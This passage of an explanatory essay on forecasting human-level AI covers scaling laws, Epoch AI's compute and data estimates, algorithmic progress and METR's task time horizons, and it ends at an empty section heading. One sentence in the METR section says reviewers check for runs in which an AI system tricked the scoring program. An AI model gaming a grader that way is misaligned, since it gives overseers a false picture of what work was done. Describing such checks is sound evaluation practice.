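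Branwen overstates how far the loss had fallen. The essay describes GPT-3 as halving GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in the natural units used above, which are 1.44 times as large. In natural units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. The smaller reduction makes the change in behaviour more striking, but it also makes the effects of a further reduction harder to guess, and Branwen didn't claim to know them.

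A more serious weakness, which Branwen acknowledges, is that the argument shows what a nearly perfect predictor would need to be able to do, but not that training will produce one. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might use its capacity to absorb more and more facts. Also, the errors that matter most barely affect the loss. Branwen calculates that always choosing the right pronoun for a name, rather than guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Subtler failures of reasoning add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the loss. Branwen infers that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, but it also follows that training puts very little pressure on a network to achieve them.

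Branwen's human benchmark is also doubtful. Branwen estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, well ahead of the models of 2020, and treats the gap as a measure of what the models still lacked. But when Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people and models predict the next token in 2022, the people did worse than even fairly small language models, which were far below human level at most intellectual work. A network can therefore beat people at prediction long before it matches them at most other intellectual work, so human-level prediction is not a useful sign of human-level AI.

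### The bitter lesson

Many people found the scaling hypothesis plausible because it fit the earlier history of AI, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, summarised in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had done much better than methods built on human knowledge.

In each of Sutton's examples, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held progress back, while computation kept getting cheaper. Researchers tried to give chess programs an understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that used search and learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the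 vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

This record is a good reason to doubt claims that AI needs some particular piece of human knowledge built in. It gives less support to the claim that *current* methods are enough, because people had to invent the methods that won, and some earlier general methods did not scale well. Someone who expects a new learning algorithm to replace today's language models can accept all of Sutton's examples. Sutton later doubted that language models follow his lesson.

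### From loss to ability

If lower loss reliably produced more ability, a forecaster could use the formula to predict what larger models will be able to do. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives some support for this link and suggests that even small differences in loss can matter a good deal. By the refitted formula, Gopher's loss was 2.000, only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to mathematics, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

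Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the connection more systematically. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. Loss therefore seems to capture most of what pretraining on a particular dataset has achieved.

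Predicting the score at a loss that no model has reached is much harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got steadily worse. Details of the set-up also mattered. Results on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, though the two versions of the test differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Some of the irregularity comes from studying too narrow a range of models, since one test showed a trend only over a wider range.

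Task scores may be hard to predict from a model's loss partly because the loss is an average. Two models can have the same average and differ on the rare tokens that a particular task depends on. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it outperformed standard curves based on average loss by 44%. This suggests that ability is more predictable than it appears from the simple formulas. But such a predictor still has to learn from tasks on which existing models have scores, and there are no scores yet for the work of a human-level AI.

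### Epoch AI's "direct approach"

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to relate a model's loss to human-level performance without relying on test scores. They argued that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of real scientists, the model must be at least about as competent as the scientists. It then remains to work out how low the loss must be for a text of a given length to pass as a scientist's.

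In this thought experiment, a judge reads a text one token at a time, initially thinking it equally likely that a person or a model wrote it. Each token is slight evidence one way or the other. If *E* really is the randomness of human text, an ideal judge gains evidence of *L* − *E*, the reducible loss, per token on average. To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or total evidence of ln 9, about 2.2. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, so an ideal judge would need about 14 tokens to identify it. After the hundredfold increase in compute, the judge would need about 32. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens the judge needs.

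Human judges are slower, because they overlook most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by dividing the evidence per token by a "slowdown" factor. Epoch AI, where they worked, used a median of 53, based on a poll of its staff. For a typical scientific paper of 5,600 tokens, the reducible loss would have to fall to about 0.021 (2.2 × 53 / 5,600). The refitted formula reaches this at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4, before counting any gain from better algorithms. With the original constants, which Epoch AI's forecast rounded, the figure is closer to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

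The compute estimate is very sensitive to these guesses because the reducible loss falls so slowly. With the refitted constants, a tenfold increase in either the required text length or the slowdown factor raises the compute about 400,000-fold. Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, corresponds to about eleven orders of magnitude of compute, more than the gap between Cotra's lifetime and long-horizon anchors.

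The method gives an upper limit on the compute required for transformative AI, so Epoch AI lowered this estimate by an amount based on judgement. It then combined the result with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

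The calculation assumes that the formula will hold across many more orders of magnitude and that a law fitted to internet text also applies to scientific papers. It also assumes that *E* is the true randomness of text, but *E* is only the level at which the fitted curve flattens. If some of *E* comes from a flaw that larger networks of the same design would share, a model could reach *E* and an ideal judge would still recognise its text as machine-written. The model's loss has to come within 0.021 of *E*, but the standard error of the refitted *E* is 0.03, so measuring the loss could not establish that the model had succeeded.

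The assumption that a model must be competent if nobody can distinguish it from a competent person is more secure, at least for work that consists of writing. But Barnett and Besiroglu note that a model can be competent and still be distinguishable from a person, since a program can play excellent Go in a style that no human would use. Their upper limit could therefore be far too high. Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of existing AI a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. A system has to get the mathematics right to produce such a proof, but the proof doesn't have to read like a mathematician's work.

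### Sudden jumps in ability

Abilities might appear suddenly even if loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, which are no better than guessing until some threshold.

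Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model earns credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden ability to add. Scoring the digits separately, or measuring the probability the model assigns to the right answer, would reveal the progress much earlier.

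This explains some of the reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' inner workings, concludes that it doesn't explain all of them, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations. Du and colleagues, for example, found that their models did no better than chance on MMLU until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. The same threshold appeared when they measured the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers. Three other sets of questions, including mathematical word problems in two languages, had almost the same threshold.

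Luck in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many copies of small networks, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly could not. A researcher who trained one network of each size might see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on which group each network fell into. Across many copies of each size, the odds of success change gradually, without the apparent threshold.

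Schaeffer's argument helps forecasters only if they have the right continuous measure in advance. Much valuable work is also scored as all-or-nothing, like the ten-digit sum. A proof with one wrong step fails, and so may a program with one serious bug. A model's usefulness can therefore rise abruptly even if its underlying skill rises smoothly. These jumps make it risky to conclude from a failure today that larger models will fail too, but they are also poor evidence that any particular missing ability will appear.

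### Whether the returns have held

The leading developers no longer publish the size, training data and loss of their best models, so outsiders can't check the formula at the largest scales. Recent studies have tested it on smaller models or old data, with mixed results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the advice to increase parameters and data together. The advice follows from the finding that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as compute grows.

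Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of the formula on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data. The formula described the data well when fitted to all of it, but when it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones became less accurate as the difference in compute grew. Forecasts of human-level AI depend on this kind of long extrapolation.

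Some apparent failures of scaling laws come from careless experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but obtained an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the size of the training steps, and larger models less so. Even with careful tuning, small errors compounded when the researchers extended the curve, and they advise against relying on its exact numbers.

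Scaling laws have held up over six years of retesting, and there is no good evidence that they fail for the most advanced models. But they have never implied constant returns. Genewein and colleagues judge that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, and describe the usual relation between compute and ability as a rapid rise followed by a plateau. A plateau on one test may only mean that the model has learned everything the test measures.

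The progress of commercial models can't settle the question either, because developers have changed how they use compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which takes more compute in training but makes the model need less in use. They also use much more compute for reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of pretraining. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit, and the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get it. Reinforcement learning can still be worth the compute, because the score measures success at the task itself. So a product may improve because of this later training, even if the gains from pretraining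 have slowed.

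## Whether computation, data and algorithms can keep growing

Scaling laws describe how much models improve with more computation and data. Forecasting when AI will reach a given level of capability also requires estimating how quickly developers will obtain more of both, and how much improvement will come from better algorithms.

### Multiplying the growth rates

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. By his comparison, this growth took language models from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a bright high-school student with GPT-4 in 2023. He expected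 another jump of that size by 2027, partly from better use of tools and reasoning, and thought it could plausibly produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak point, because it isn't a measurement and equal multiples of compute need not produce equal steps in ability. Genewein and colleagues use the same method but say that exponential growth in effective compute might produce exponential growth in abilities, only linear growth, or anything in between.

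They multiply three yearly growth rates. Computation per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They also consider what happens if spending stops growing.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
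|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded to 10 | 10 billion-fold |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, rounded to 4 | 1 million-fold |
| Hardware only | 1.5 | 58-fold |

If spending stayed flat, growth over the decade would be 10,000 times smaller, but it would still be a millionfold, as much as the full trend would deliver in six years. Genewein and colleagues apply the fourfold annual rate to the cost of running AI, so a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

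The tenfold rate describes all the effective compute in the world. The effective compute used in the largest training run may grow at a different rate, because companies may use new chips to serve customers or run experiments. The calculation also assumes that the three rates are independent, meaning that algorithms would improve just as quickly if spending stopped growing.

### Chips, power and money

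Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

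This 2.5 includes better chips and higher spending, so it should be compared with 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, or about 560 million-fold over a decade. That is roughly an eighteenth of the headline figure.

Compute for training the leading language models has grown faster than this, about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's AI compute grows because they don't yet use most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than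 half.

That doesn't leave room for many more years of faster growth. If their share is 40%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would have 64% of the world's compute after one year and all of it after two. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. A company could still enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips from other work, but only for a while.

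Electricity would take longer to constrain growth. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI counted AI chips worldwide with the computing power of over 15 million H100s. Together they need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. If installed computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the work chips do per watt grows 1.5-fold, power demand grows 1.67-fold a year. It would reach about 130 gigawatts in five years, roughly a quarter of average US electricity use. After ten years it would be about 1,650 gigawatts, nearly half the electricity the world now generates.

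The money would run out sooner. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $15 trillion in three years, about an eighth of the world's economic output, and approach $100 trillion two years later. The largest buyers are also nearing the limit of what they can pay for from current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend their reserves. Spending can keep growing this way for some time, but not at the past decade's rate for another decade. The 10 billion-fold figure is therefore unrealistic as a forecast unless algorithms improve much faster than threefold a year.

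### The stock of human text

The supply of human text grows far more slowly than the supply of chips. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes very low-quality text and allows for training on the rest several times. If trends continued, they expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

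At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training on *D* tokens takes about 0.3 × *D*² FLOP, so this stock of 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of roughly 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level around the beginning of 2028. Developers who train on more tokens per parameter, as many now do, would use up the stock sooner.

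Sceptics conclude that progress from pretraining has to end before it reaches human-level AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out their case in a 2023 essay, *Will Scaling Work?* The essay's rough extrapolation of scaling curves implies that training an AI to write a good scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ FLOP and several orders of magnitude more text than seemed to exist. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly predicted in a 2024 talk that pretraining in its familiar form would end because there is only one internet.

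The size of the shortfall depends almost entirely on how much computation training is assumed to need. By the rule above, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP needs about 2,000 times the estimated stock of text. But the refitted Chinchilla constants put the computation needed to train a model to write human-quality scientific papers at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of that size needs about 400 trillion tokens, not much more than the stock. Human text is finite, as the sceptics say, but the claim that it falls far short rests on an extrapolation that can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

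Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times was nearly as good as having new text, but that further repetition eventually stopped helping. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a benefit from repetition, so reusing text doesn't raise it further.

Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, has more potential. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed only 3% of the training compute. But the best model in the world has no stronger model to learn from. If a model trains on its own unfiltered output, it can lose rare knowledge and repeat its own mistakes, so developers need some way to select the good attempts,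 such as running tests on the programs it writes. Genewein and colleagues think that training a system on its own interactions, in simulation and in the real world, may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly.

The data shortage is therefore a serious problem for forecasts that rely on ever larger pretraining runs on human text. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that current methods are enough, because those methods include reinforcement learning, which doesn't need people to write the answers.

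### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and estimating how much less computation later methods need to reach it. A 10-fold gain means that the new method needs a tenth of the computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites two well-known results. The study of image classifiers that Cotra relied on found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

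Epoch AI's essay describes two ways to estimate how quickly algorithms improve, both of which have serious problems. Researchers can pick a test score and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. There are often only a handful of such models, and one line implied progress of 30,000-fold a year. Researchers can also fit a statistical model that relates compute, release date and performance. Ho and colleagues did this, implicitly assuming that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than they estimated. In both approaches, researchers often have to guess how much compute a model took to train.

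Genewein and colleagues' threefold rate comes from image classifiers, and they say that studies of language models found similar or perhaps higher rates. They also cite a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, who combined many benchmarks into one scale and found a rate of about sixfold a year for modern models. The estimates cover different years and different kinds of performance. Benchmark scores can reflect training done after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not measure, but they also rise when developers train for the test. Over ten years, the difference between threefold and sixfold a year compounds to a factor of about 1,000.

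Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models researchers compare. One objection to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* was that some models, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama, had reached their scores by using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. The next models to match them then look extremely efficient, though the best algorithms may have improved much less. Estimates can also be too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as clusters grow, but from outside, a company that succeeds at this seems only to have bought more compute.

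Epoch AI's essay collects estimates of how much more efficient pretraining becomes each year, with error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess, which includes later training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though their network designs aren't very different. The essay suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, such as filtered web pages and synthetic text written for particular tasks, which would make the term "algorithmic progress" misleading.

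### Improvements that depend on scale

Another possible explanation for the large figures is that some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small Transformer and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, cut it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, compared with the published estimate of 22,000-fold.

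They then compared the LSTM with the Transformer at different scales, and the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. By Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two innovations made up 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

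This distorts estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. In those two measurements, the Transformer's advantage was about four times as large with thirty times the compute. If that relation held and training compute grew fourfold a year, the measured gain over the LSTM would rise about 1.8-fold every year, even with no new algorithms after 2017. A researcher who compared each year's models with an LSTM would record this as steady algorithmic progress, while one who compared them with the original Transformer would find none.

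Multiplying the growth rates then counts some of the effect of compute twice. It also makes the calculation with frozen spending too optimistic, since slower growth in compute would slow the measured progress in algorithms. If the algorithmic rate fell from threefold to twofold, for example, effective compute would grow 59,000-fold in ten years instead of a millionfold.

The evidence for such a large effect is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest networks had 29 million parameters, and they extended the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also did not count gains from better data in their total. Epoch AI's essay notes that abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

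Davidson argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the distortion is also smaller if developers compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company tests the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. Both years' models are Transformers, so the advantage over the LSTM cancels out. The bias in companies' own recent figures may therefore be modest even if the 22,000-fold estimate is heavily biased. Davidson suggests that companies publish the numbers needed to check this.

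### Leading models trained with under 10²⁶ operations

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, gave outsiders some of the missing information. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models and discusses their training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has been so rapid in recent years that it has been the main source of growth in abilities. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

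According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, so they may also need more compute.

Even so, the statement undermines forecasts based on raw compute. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and a year of fivefold growth would have brought the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷. Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a twenty-fifth of that. Forecasters therefore can't judge how close AI is to human level from the size of the largest run, and a limit on chips or power need not stop progress. The statement also weakens some of the evidence for scaling. If better methods produced most of the recent gains,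 those gains don't show that more computation alone would have been enough, and continued progress depends on researchers finding more improvements.

Kaplan's statement also fits the higher estimates of algorithmic progress better than the lower ones. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms contribute 45% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, they contribute 72%. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress.

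Recent pretraining results give no sign that improvements are running out. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three models from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss, measured on different data, has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this, but OpenAI keeps its training compute secret. Combined scores on ability tests have not accelerated as much. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test dataset was small.

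Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A chip shortage could therefore slow the search for better algorithms even if no single training run needed more chips.

### Which input is likely to run short first

Money looks likely to be the first constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the largest buyers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Spending could still grow, but its growth now depends increasingly on lenders and investors. Chip production would be the next constraint. Epoch AI expects that leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would tie their growth more closely to total chip production.

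Villalobos and colleagues' range for when human text will run out, 2026 to 2032, starts just as early, but it depends on training runs continuing to grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. Even at 200 tokens per parameter, it needs less than a fifth. Genewein and colleagues think there may be no major obstacle before the end of the decade, in which case effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold by then. They think it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits in that time.

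## Extending trends in the tasks AI can complete

Effective compute measures what goes into AI systems, so forecasters who extend it still have to guess what those systems will be able to do. Other forecasters extend a trend in the tasks that AI systems can complete. The best-known measurements of this trend are METR's time horizons, for which METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

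### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that require skills used in research or software engineering. The shortest take a person less than a minute and the longest more than eight hours. A program scores each result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the professionals' successful attempts. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed. Each AI system attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

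For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

- *p* is the probability that the system completes a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half.
- β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

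According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged about 0.6 on the original tasks. At that value, a system with a four-hour horizon would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon at 80% reliability would be about a fifth of the horizon at 50%, so the 3.1 hours that METR measured for the Mythos preview at 80% corresponds to roughly 15 hours at 50%.

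Finally, METR plots each system's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the fitted curves don't create the trend.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would solve 98% of the tasks. GPT-5 would solve far fewer with six attempts, because it fails some tasks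 every time.

### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. Growth also seemed faster from 2024, but that was based on only six models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released that January, expanded the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The growth rate depends on both the tasks and the starting year:

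| Models released from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original estimates for the earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the faster growth in the new version comes from revised estimates rather than new models. For example, METR lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

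*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

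A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubled every seven months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between version 1.1's figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024, so it doesn't clearly show that growth has sped up or slowed down since January. Early in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. No slowdown was apparent by November.

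### From a working week to a working year

If the latest result is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away. To complete year-long tasks with 80% reliability, AI needs another 2.3 doublings if β stays at 0.6. Counting from November 2026, the trend reaches these targets on the following dates:

| Doubling time | One working year at 50% reliability | One working year at 80% reliability |
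|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 131 days (since 2023, version 1.1) | November 2028 | September 2029 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | November 2029 | February 2031 |

The choice of doubling time changes the first date by 16 months and the second by almost two years. Even at the slowest rate, AI would be able to complete year-long software tasks within five years, so the difference between these rates is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation human-level AI needs. But all the dates depend on one of the rates continuing.

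Cotra made a forecast on January 14, 2026 that shows how well this kind of extrapolation can work. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December.

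November's figure of about 40 hours is close to the top of the range that Cotra gave in January. The faster rate since 2024 would have produced a better forecast. At that rate, doubling every 109 days, five hours in late November 2025 becomes about 50 hours a year later, but in January she couldn't tell whether the recent speed-up was real. Her revised guess of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 may be too high, because growing from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months even at the November rate. Extending the trend has therefore been useful over about a year, but forecasters have had trouble knowing which period's growth rate to use.

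Cotra also questions whether AI needs a time horizon of a year to complete a year's work. A software project that takes one person many months can usually be divided among several people, unlike debugging a single failing test, where each step depends on the last. If AI agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the pieces. AI agents are also cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed records of their work.

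She doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can complete without understanding the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs, which would be much shorter than one person's time for work that divides easily. METR's definition excludes the simplest cases, since a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. But if most long projects divide well, AI could be able to complete them long before the dates in the table.

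### How accurate the horizons are

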